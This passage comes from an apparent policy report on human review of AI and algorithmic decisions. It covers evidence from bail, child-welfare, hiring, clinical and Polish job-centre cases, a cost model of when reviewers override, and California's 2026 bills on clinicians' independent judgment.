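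Rank and years in a job do not guarantee that a reviewer can notice when the AI is wrong. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied US bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. It estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking events. Some of these findings rest on indirect estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. If the result holds, judges with the same power to override will differ widely in how well they protect against the algorithm's errors.

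### Information that the AI does not have

The best evidence that ordinary staff can correct a faulty system comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that estimates risk from administrative records and displays a score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

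A software fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often a zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest.

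The extra investigations reflected more than caution. In that same range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families they investigated. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, workers investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

Workers were less reliable at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They closed the other 43 percent of the mistaken cases even though this required approval, but that was only 9 percentage points higher than their rate for all marked cases.

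De-Arteaga and colleagues believe access to the underlying record mattered most. A worker had heard the call and could open the county's data system, which had the family's correct history even when the model's copy was wrong. The workers had also done the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to read a raw file. The tool displayed only a score, without reasons or inputs. The researchers could not say whether showing the inputs would have exposed the errors or tempted workers to skip the file.

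These results do not prove that workers noticed the errors. Workers who read the file first and paid little attention to the score would have produced much the same pattern. The workers in the study did not ignore the tool altogether, because investigations of the highest-risk cases rose from 58 to 71 percent after it was introduced. The safeguard may work equally well whether workers spot a bad score or rely more on better information. The "correct" scores are only what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so the study shows that people can make up for bad data but gives much less evidence that they can make up for faults in the model's design.

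The 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in a European experiment had no such extra information. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals, recruited in Italy and Germany, each chose between two applicants for a job or loan twelve times. The applicants were real volunteers who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

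Of these professionals, 460 decided alone and the others received advice from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. One version of the model, given to 477 of them, used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A second version, given to 474, used neither characteristic. The researchers told each group which version it had. They warned users of the first version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and they displayed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

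Participants followed the two models equally often. The discriminatory model pushed their choices against women and Italians, although professionals deciding alone had tended to favour women. But participants followed neither model closely, and picked the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. Participants' low trust in the AI did not make them any better at rejecting bad advice.

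The warning and the display showed the fault clearly, so participants probably noticed it. They may have accepted the discrimination or not cared about it. Following either model would have earned most of them more money, so there was no error to catch in terms of their pay. The stakes were a few euros, and a manager hiring a real colleague might choose differently.

### What helps, and what only seems to

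One obvious remedy is to have the reviewer judge the case before she sees the output. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which an early piece of information pulls later judgments towards it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders with 70 US physicians. They used a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's. The AI gave its opinion first to 27 of the physicians. The other 43 answered alone, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers.

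The physicians in the second group scored 75 percent before they saw the AI's opinion and 82 percent afterwards. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, the opposite of what we would expect if anchoring were a problem.

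This is probably because the AI was good. It averaged 87 percent working alone, so physicians who moved towards its answer were usually moving in the right direction. The researchers planted no errors, and the trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. Writing down an answer first lets reviewers compare it with the AI's, but doesn't give them a reason to prefer their own. The dermatologists who used CORA had all committed to an answer first, and they still gave up a correct one 15 times out of 23 when a citation seemed to support the AI.

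Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the physician's answers. They checked how often its list of diagnoses contained all three of the physician's own. This happened in 3 percent of sampled cases when the AI went first, and in 48 percent when it had already seen the physician's answers, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. A hospital that wants a second opinion from an AI should therefore withhold the physician's answer until the AI has given its own.

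Telling physicians how far to trust each piece of advice had a clearer benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

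The rating was the average of assessments by three other language models from different families. In effect, the physicians had help from a panel of AI reviewers, and the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the general accuracy figure. The errors may also have been unusually easy for the panel to find, because the researchers had inserted them into one model's advice and there was no particular reason for the other three to make the same ones. When a model makes an error of its own, on a rare disease or a misleading history, other models may well make the same error and give the advice a green light.

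Explanations have a worse record. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues review earlier studies in which heatmaps on medical images made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses, and citations raised people's trust in an answer even when researchers had picked the citations at random.

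An explanation helps a reviewer notice an error if it contains something she can check and find false. Otherwise it only gives her another reason to accept the output. Many of the passages CORA cited were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed for a correct answer, and physicians did not reliably distinguish them from passages that had it. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that flag weak searches and show whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Nobody has yet shown that either change would help reviewers catch a larger share of errors.

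There is less evidence about time and training. None of these experiments gave one group more time than another, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would catch with an extra five minutes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice. Reviewers probably need more time for hard cases, but the physicians in Pakistan had twelve minutes per case and still did much worse with flawed advice.

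Training on the known errors of a particular system may be more useful to reviewers than general lessons on AI. A doctor who learns that a system underestimates how long people who live alone need in rehabilitation can look for that in a file. If she knows only that language models sometimes invent facts, she can't tell which of today's forty outputs to doubt. However, the hiring professionals followed their model even though they knew exactly what was wrong with it. In later interviews, some of them asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

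### How reviewers lose the skill

Reviewers usually learn to judge cases without the AI by working without it. Once the AI makes the first proposal in every case, they get less of that practice. They may also start waiting for the software to mark a spot before they examine it. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small interview study, cites a review that describes loss of skill as a gradual risk that grows as physicians have fewer chances to reason through a diagnosis themselves.

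The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

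All 19 doctors were experienced, so a fall of 6 points within months would be alarming if the AI caused it. The design leaves that uncertain, because the researchers compared different patients at different times and had no control group of similar centres without AI. Changes in who came for examination, in the doctors' workload or in how the centres chose patients for the AI could account for part of the fall. A few months are also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered, or whether they had lost a skill or only a habit of attention. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI and then test all of them without it.

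The study measured how well doctors find adenomas unaided, not how well they notice the AI's mistakes. But one important type of mistake is failing to mark a growth, and noticing that mistake requires the doctor to find the growth without a prompt.

Doctors and caseworkers who start their careers with an AI beside them may never learn to judge cases without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised this concern about Allegheny County. The workers who made up for the faulty scores there had learned to screen calls before the scores were introduced, and the researchers did not know whether later recruits would do as well. An employer could keep staff in practice by having them decide some cases without AI, but this would slow the work and, if the AI is more accurate than they are, lead to some extra errors.

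### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Language models now often score higher than physicians on written cases. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, both groups that worked with the AI did better than physicians alone but no better than the AI alone.

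*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern on a larger scale, pooling 106 experiments from many fields. On average, humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when the humans were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. Losses were typical of decision tasks, the kind reviewers do. The combination still beat humans alone on average, so giving people the AI can help, but the result is a reason not to expect a reviewer to improve on a strong AI.

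By the dermatology study's counts, CORA alone would have answered 644 of the 736 questions correctly, while the physicians working with it got 608 right. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they kept their own mistaken answer. When the physicians and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, it was CORA 78 percent of the time.

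A reviewer improves accuracy only if she is right more often than the AI in the cases where she overrides it, which is possible even if she is less accurate overall. Suppose the AI is right in 90 percent of cases and she would be right in 75, but the AI does badly with patients whose notes are incomplete. She improves on the AI if she overrides it only for those patients, after phoning them to fill the gaps, but she lowers accuracy if she overrides it whenever she disagrees. Her expertise then lies more in knowing which cases the AI gets wrong, and in having information it lacks, than in being a better diagnostician.

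Written test cases understate this second advantage because they give the AI a tidy history with the examination and laboratory results, whereas a physician has to question the patient and decide what to look for. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases assumed this work had been done and did not test it. A reviewer who works only from the same file as the AI, as an insurer's doctor may, has little of this advantage.

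Counting right and wrong answers also gives every error the same weight. A reviewer who wrongly rejects two harmless suggestions but stops one fatal dose lowers the average accuracy, yet may well be worth having. To catch such a dose, she needs to know which errors would be dangerous and check those cases most closely.

A reviewer's own cases rarely show her where the AI fails, as with the insurer's wrong refusals of rehabilitation, so someone with records of many cases has to work it out for her. Everett and colleagues describe how Wilder and colleagues (2020) studied how well pathologists detect breast cancer in lymph nodes, then trained a model to do best where the pathologists were weakest and to learn when to refer a case to them.

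## What lets a reviewer act on a disagreement?

A reviewer who believes that an AI output is wrong may still let it stand, because overriding it can mean more work or risk for her than leaving the error in place. She may have to write a justification, get a supervisor's approval, or be held responsible for the override if the AI turns out to have been right. The physicians in the diagnostic trials faced none of these obstacles, so those trials are better evidence of whether people notice errors than of whether they act on them at work.

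### A simple decision rule

A short formula can make the trade-off clearer. It is an invented illustration, not a tested model of how reviewers behave, and it has four terms:

- p is the reviewer's belief that the output is wrong, as a probability from 0 to 1.
- L is the personal cost to her of leaving an error in place.
- W is the personal cost to her of a wrong override.
- k is the fixed cost of any override, right or wrong, such as the time it takes, the written reasons or a supervisor's approval.

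If she lets the output stand, her expected cost is pL. If she overrides it, she bears k whatever happens, and also W if the output was right, so her expected cost is k + (1 − p)W. Overriding is the cheaper choice for her when

p > (W + k) / (L + W)

The right-hand side is a threshold, meaning how sure she must be before an override is worth it to her.

| Situation | L | W | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
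| Both mistakes cost her the same and overriding is free | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| She must also write a long justification | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Overriding is free, but errors she leaves in place rarely come back to her | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| The justification costs her as much as leaving an error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With a threshold of 80 percent, the reviewer lets through an output that she thinks is 75 percent likely to be wrong. If k reaches L, she gains nothing even from an override she knows is correct, so no degree of certainty gives her a reason to override.

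These losses are the reviewer's, not the patient's or applicant's, but they include her guilt. A doctor who would lie awake over a wrong refusal has a high L whatever the terms of her contract.

### Who sets the costs

Managers set much of L and W through pay and targets. An insurer's spending target or a platform's accuracy score for moderators can change either without changing what the reviewer knows about the case. Exposure to malpractice claims can do the same for clinicians.

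L also depends on whether anyone will trace the error to her. If she would lose 1 when an uncorrected error is discovered, but only one in five is discovered, L is 0.2. A wrong override is usually easier to trace to her because it has her name on it, while a wrong output that she accepted looks partly like the software's mistake.

The software's designers control part of k. If the AI's proposal takes effect unless the reviewer intervenes, only disagreeing takes work. An employer can reduce that difference by asking for reasons either way. If agreeing also has a fixed cost, a, the threshold becomes (W + k − a)/(L + W). When a and k are both 0.6 and W equals L, the threshold returns to 50 percent.

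A reviewer's willingness to override also depends on who can reverse her. Suppose L and W are both 1 and k is 0, but a supervisor reverses a quarter of her correct overrides and counts them as mistakes. Each time, she bears W for the supposed mistake and L for the error that goes through. Her threshold rises from 50 to 67 percent. If the supervisor reverses half of her correct overrides, she gains nothing by overriding even when she is certain.

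A ban on retaliation can lower both W and k. A manager who punishes only wrong overrides raises W. If k is zero, the threshold still stays below 100 percent however heavy the punishment, so a reviewer who is certain can act. A manager who resents every override, even correct ones, raises k, which can push the threshold above 100 percent. A rule that protects reviewers only from blame for honest mistakes would therefore not prevent this more damaging pressure.

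Colleagues can also discourage a reviewer from overruling the AI, even without any formal penalty. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an experiment on social norms and AI advice, found that people felt more regret when they went against the norm. It made no significant difference whether the norm came from colleagues or superiors. In an office where everyone accepts the AI's proposals, W is probably higher for that reason alone. But the study also found that using AI led to stronger regret than relying on human advice. That would raise L, so the net effect could go either way.

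### Poland's job centres

Counsellors in Polish job centres could override a computer's decision but hardly ever did. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. The software scored the answers to 24 questions by fixed rules and did not learn from data. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes.

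Counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to a labour ministry figure cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each in 2014, so that rate amounts to one or two changes per caseload. Later work by the same researchers also puts the rate low, at under 4 percent. Counsellors did know they could override the profile, since 49.3 percent had done so at least once.

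Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this reluctance partly to the written justification that counsellors had to type for each change. Writing it took time, and the ministry could inspect it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every profile change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives similar reasons: staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

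In the decision rule, k was high because time was so short. In 2015, 69 percent of the interviews took four minutes or less, so a justification that took four minutes to write would at least have doubled the time spent on each of those people. The warning and the fear of supervisors raised W, or raised k if supervisors disliked all changes.

L was probably low. Unemployed people could not appeal against their profile, and some did not know which one they had. One man asked his interviewer what the profiles were. A counsellor who left someone in the wrong category was therefore unlikely to hear about it again. Job centres that scored well on efficiency indicators also received extra money, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. This encouraged staff to give the scarce programme places to the people most likely to find work, and gave them little financial reason to help someone the software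 had rated unlikely to find it.

The low override rate could mean that counsellors suppressed their disagreements, but a very accurate tool would also produce few overrides. However, an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites found that 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. This evidence is indirect, because a job centre's opinion of the tool is not the same as a counsellor's doubt about one person's profile. There was no group of job centres without the justification duty, so the effect of the paperwork cannot be separated from that of time or fear.

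Some counsellors acted on their disagreement through the questionnaire answers instead of officially changing the profile. The questionnaire listed 22 reasons why a person might struggle to find work, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. Some counsellors ticked whatever came closest, such as "too much competition". Another strategy was to choose answers that put a homeless person in the third profile, whatever the scoring would otherwise have produced. This avoided the justification required for a change of profile, but it left the person with access to less help. The official override rate did not include these interventions.

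Job centres also differed in how they used the system. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) reports that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) identifies four groups of factors that shaped oversight in the Polish case: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that lead people to over-rely on a system and neglected these factors. This matters to employers because a course on automation bias would not have given a Polish counsellor more time or stopped her from worrying about her supervisor.

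In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used, and the government then abandoned it. Counsellors could override the system, but this had not prevented the problems that state auditors found, including a risk of discrimination.

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool's highest scores, but they still closed many of the cases it had scored that high by mistake. Requiring approval does not stop all overrides if staff have good information and expect to be taken seriously. However, the workers corrected mistakenly low scores more reliably, and they needed no special approval to investigate those families. A higher k would produce this difference, but so would a natural fear of missing a child in danger.

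### Changing the cost of an override

Designers can add steps or effort to accepting an AI's output or to overruling it. *SimClinician* (2025) tested a confirmation step in a simulation of psychologists working with a diagnostic AI. Requiring confirmation added only a little time but increased acceptance of the AI's suggestions. Under two of the simulated policies, it also made one type of override 2 to 3 percentage points less common. Because the psychologists were simulated, these results follow from the programmers' assumptions about how clinicians respond to effort. They illustrate how a little extra effort could change decisions, but do not measure how much it would change them in a real clinic.

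Other proposals move the effort earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends "strategic friction", which makes a person do some thinking before or alongside the AI. One form is to have the reviewer record her own decision before she sees the AI's recommendation. The dermatologists' results suggest that this does little to counter persuasion, but it may do more to reduce k. Once she has typed her decision and reasons, she can override the AI without writing anything more, and the software can keep her decision unless she changes it.

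*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and ensuring that overriding doesn't hurt their careers when they are measured by how many cases they complete. These recommendations depend on each other, because a reviewer who has 60 files to finish and must justify each decision will probably paste the same sentence into all of them. It therefore also recommends managing the workload so that people have time to deliberate, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

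There is little evidence on which of these arrangements works best. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, noted in *Humans in the Loop* (2025) that little research existed on what human oversight should look like in practice. A useful trial would randomly assign real reviewers to justify only their overrides, every decision, or no decisions, and then compare the groups' catch rates and false override rates.

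### Paying reviewers to look

The decision rule starts from a belief, p, that the reviewer has already formed. Forming it takes effort, which she may not make if careful checking earns her nothing. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies this problem with a formal model in which a worker chooses how much effort to put into checking an AI's output. More effort makes her more likely to catch an error if there is one, but each extra unit of effort is more burdensome and helps less than the last.

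The paper proves that if reviewers' pay depends only on how accurate the final results are, the cost of getting any effort from them grows without limit as the AI improves. This generalises a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025).

Suppose, for example, that checking a case takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, checking raises the chance of a correct result by 5 percentage points, so she needs a bonus of at least $20 per correct result to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases, checking adds only half a point, and the bonus must be at least $200. She would receive most of that money for cases that the AI had already got right.

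Many reviewers would check without a bonus, out of conscience or professional pride, which weakens this conclusion. But the model does show a flaw in accuracy bonuses. When the AI is good, a reviewer who accepts everything scores almost as well as one who checks every file. Under the 2011 bank guidance, banks could instead reward validators for the quality and candour of their criticism.

### How bank supervisors protect control staff

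US bank supervisors wrote more general rules on pay after the financial crisis that began in 2007. *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, issued by the Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies, set three principles. Incentive pay should give employees no reason to take excessive risks for the sake of a reward. It should also work alongside the bank's risk controls without weakening them, and the bank's board should oversee it actively as part of sound governance.

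The agencies' guidance covered employees who arranged risky transactions even if an independent risk function had to approve each one. The agencies warned that badly balanced pay could lead such employees to weaken or get around the controls, for example by giving control staff inaccurate or incomplete information. An insurer's reviewer could be misled in the same way. If her own pay does not depend on her decisions but the staff who prepare her files earn more when she upholds a refusal, they have a reason to leave out the letter from the patient's specialist.

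The guidance also described ways to make pay reflect risks that appear late. A bank could postpone a bonus well beyond the period in which the employee earned it, then reduce it if losses emerged. An employer of reviewers could hold back part of any bonus until appeals had ended, and reduce it for errors that a careful reviewer should have caught. That would raise L, but it would not have helped in Poland, where nobody could appeal. It might also make reviewers override too readily unless wrong overrides reduced the bonus too.

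Before they introduce a pay scheme, large banks should also assess whether it is likely to reward imprudent risk-taking. The agencies suggested simulating what employees would receive under different levels of performance and risk. A hospital or insurer could use the decision rule to do a rough version of this, working out what a reviewer would gain or lose from a correct override, a wrong override and an error she let through.

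Stature also protects reviewers. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, addressed it in a consultation draft, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013). The draft referred to earlier expectations about the stature, resources, authority and independence of risk-management and internal-audit functions. It also listed signs that a bank's leaders take challenge seriously. These included the board and senior management systematically monitoring how quickly managers deal with issues that control functions raise, and having ways to reduce the influence of dominant personalities, such as succession planning.

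These protections suit a department better than a single reviewer. A bank's risk function has a chief risk officer who can take a dispute to the board, and its staff work apart from the people they challenge. A person who reviews individual outputs often works inside the operation whose speed and costs she affects, under a team leader who has his own targets. Her employer could give her some equivalent protection by placing reviewers under a senior professional who does not answer for those targets, and by reporting to its board how many overrides managers reversed and why. According to the Board's draft, a good tone at the top is "far from sufficient", and behaviour in the middle of the organisation matters too. Most reviewers' immediate managers probably influence W and k more than the directors do.

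### The case for making overrides costly

Organisations can have good reasons to make overrides harder. An organisation may have adopted the AI partly to treat similar cases alike, and easy overrides let each reviewer apply her own preferences instead. If reviewers are less accurate than the AI, many of their overrides will replace a correct output with a wrong one. Even requiring a page of written reasons may be worth the trouble if it makes a reviewer think again.

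Judges provide the strongest evidence for this view. They have high rank and can depart from a risk score without anyone's permission. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that several studies found frequent overrides. It also cites Stevenson and Doleac (2024), who found that a convicted person's age, race, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. Black people received longer sentences, which, according to the review, suggests that bias may have caused some of the departures. This finding and the poor record of most bail judges' overrides are a serious objection to making overrides easy.

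Not every departure is an error, however. A judge who gives a nineteen-year-old a lighter sentence than his risk score suggests may be showing mercy, which the score does not measure. Making every departure burdensome would also discourage the minority of judges who outperform the algorithm.

A high k also selects for confidence rather than accuracy. If the threshold is 80 percent, a careful reviewer who is 70 percent sure lets the output stand, while a prejudiced one who is 95 percent sure overrides it. There are fewer overrides, but they may be no fairer. The Polish counsellors' handling of homelessness suggests that a high k can also lead staff to change the inputs instead, where nobody can check for bias.

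How sure a reviewer should be before overriding the AI depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does to the people affected. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 refusals, and a reviewer disagrees with 40 of those and with 95 of the correct ones. Only about 30 percent of her disagreements are justified. If both mistakes do equal harm, she should let the refusals stand unless she can find out more. If a wrong refusal does five times as much harm as a mistaken approval, and we ignore the time she spends, she should override whenever the chance that a refusal is wrong exceeds 1/(5 + 1), or about 17 percent. She should therefore override all 135, which would prevent 200 units of harm and cause 95, counting each mistaken approval as one unit. An employer that wants her to use that threshold has to make the consequences for her worse when she leaves a wrong refusal in place than when she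 grants a mistaken approval.

Employers can also address bias and inconsistency after the decision instead of obstructing all overrides in advance. A reviewer could override at once and give a short reason, and an independent colleague could later examine a random sample of her overrides and agreements. The sample could show that she departs from the AI more often for one group of people than for another. However, a wrong override would take effect before anyone examined it. Where such a mistake could do serious and irreversible harm, as with a large dose of a dangerous drug, a second person's approval beforehand is worth the delay, provided someone is available to give it quickly.

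## Can clinicians overrule AI recommendations about their patients?

A physician in a US hospital can usually reject an AI recommendation without asking anyone's permission. She has a licence and years of training and, unlike most reviewers, she can examine the person concerned. She may still hesitate because she fears a lawsuit, or because her employer expects her to see more patients than she could if she checked carefully. Nurses have licences too, but hospitals often require them to follow a protocol after an alert, and some need a physician's approval to depart from it.

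### When a nurse disagrees with an alert

*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, 2023, Wall Street Journal) describes an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California who received an alert that her patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She had worked with cancer patients for 15 years and believed the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can produce a similar blood count. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but risked discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood.

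Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by their union, National Nurses United. Of these, 24 percent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against a patient's interests. Within that group, 17 percent could override the algorithm themselves, 34 percent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 percent could not override it at all. The union campaigns against many uses of AI in hospitals, and the nurses were reporting their own opinions, so the survey can't show how often they were right. It is better evidence that hospitals differ in how much authority they give nurses.

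In the decision rule from the previous section, having to find a doctor during a night shift adds to k, the fixed burden of an override, and the threat of discipline adds to W, the penalty for a wrong override. A hospital can justify both obstacles for a sepsis alert if the protocol requires only a blood test, because an unnecessary test does little harm and untreated sepsis can kill within hours.

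That defence is weaker when the protocol itself is dangerous. Perrone (2025), in the Associated Press's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, described a nurse in Nevada whose hospital's computer flagged a new patient for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, which is risky for a patient on dialysis. The nurse saw that this patient was on dialysis, but his supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol. The patient was given a slow infusion instead, but only after a nearby physician stepped in. The nurse had the expertise to notice the problem but lacked the standing to change the treatment himself.

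### California's law on independent judgment

The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, sponsored two bills on this problem in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September.

AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when a patient's care is informed by a clinical decision support system, an AI system whose output helps clinicians decide on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Hospitals, clinics and medical practices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). These providers may not let AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

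Earlier drafts asked for more.

| Version | Main duty of the hospital, clinic or practice |
|---|---|
| Before 23 April | Not to use AI to replace a licensed professional's judgment |
| 23 April | To ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on the AI's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgment when approving one |
| 2 July | To take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional retains the ability to exercise independent judgment |
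| Signed 30 September | The same as in July |

The original ban would have stopped hospitals from using AI for activities including patient assessments, diagnoses and hand-offs, according to National Nurses United's fact sheet for legislators. The California Hospital Association objected that this would affect almost every interaction in health care, including predictive alerts and summaries that electronic records already produce. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records that legislators replaced the ban with the April wording to address such objections. That version also carried civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

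The hospitals still objected. *Vote NO on AB 1979* (Farouk, 2026), written on behalf of the association's nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, argued that the definition of a clinical decision was so broad that it included a discharge summary drafted by software. Farouk also called the duty to "ensure" independent judgment "structurally unenforceable", because the hospital would be held responsible for something only the clinician controls.

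A hospital decides how many patients a physician sees, whether the AI's proposal takes effect by default, and what happens to her if she rejects it, though Farouk was right that it can't make her think. The California legislators could have listed conditions that favour independent judgment, as bank supervisors did for validators in 2011, but they reduced the duty instead.

The bill changed in stages, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show. First "exercises" became "retains the ability to exercise". Later "ensure" became "take reasonable steps to ensure", and the rule against decisions based solely on AI disappeared. The final text also omits the express civil penalties. The California Hospital Association ended up neutral, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

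The most important change is from exercising judgment to being able to exercise it. A physician who accepts 300 recommendations in a row without reading them is still able to disagree, so her hospital has probably complied with the final version, though it would have broken the law under the April draft. The hospital may still have failed to comply if it gave her so little time that she could not have disagreed in practice. Some descriptions of the law miss this change. The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) that providers must take reasonable steps to ensure that a clinician "exercises" independent judgment, which is closer to the abandoned draft.

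The law could still help nurses, since it covers every licensed health professional acting within their scope of practice. A nurse who isn't allowed to depart from a sepsis protocol could argue that her hospital has taken away her ability to exercise judgment. The hospital could answer that she can use her judgment by calling a physician. No court has had to choose between these readings.

It is also unclear who would bring such a case. Medical boards can discipline physicians who violate the law, and the licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A hospital that pressures its nurses to accept alerts is not obviously practising without a licence, and AB 1979 sets no specific penalty for that pressure. The law also does not regulate pay or targets. "Independent" describes the clinician's own judgment, so it does not cover a bonus for finishing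 more cases.

### The vetoed ban on retaliation

AB 2575 would have given clinicians more standing. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), barred employers from retaliating against workers who provide direct patient care "based solely on" their override of, or reliance on, an AI output. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief and fined the employer.

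Under the bill, clinicians still had to meet the standard of care, which is the level of skill and care that a reasonably careful colleague would show. They also had to follow their employer's written procedures, except any that required them to accept an AI's output or refrain from overriding it. A hospital therefore could not have justified punishing a nurse by citing a rule that she must obey every alert.

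This bill, too, lost provisions in the legislature. The March draft protected a worker's request to override an output as well as the override itself, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). That would have helped nurses who can only request an override because they need a physician's approval. The final version did not mention requests. The April draft required hospitals to tell staff in writing that they may override an output when the standard of care or the law requires it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The June draft, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026), replaced that notice with a right to request information about the system. The bill that reached the governor included neither the notice nor the right to request information.

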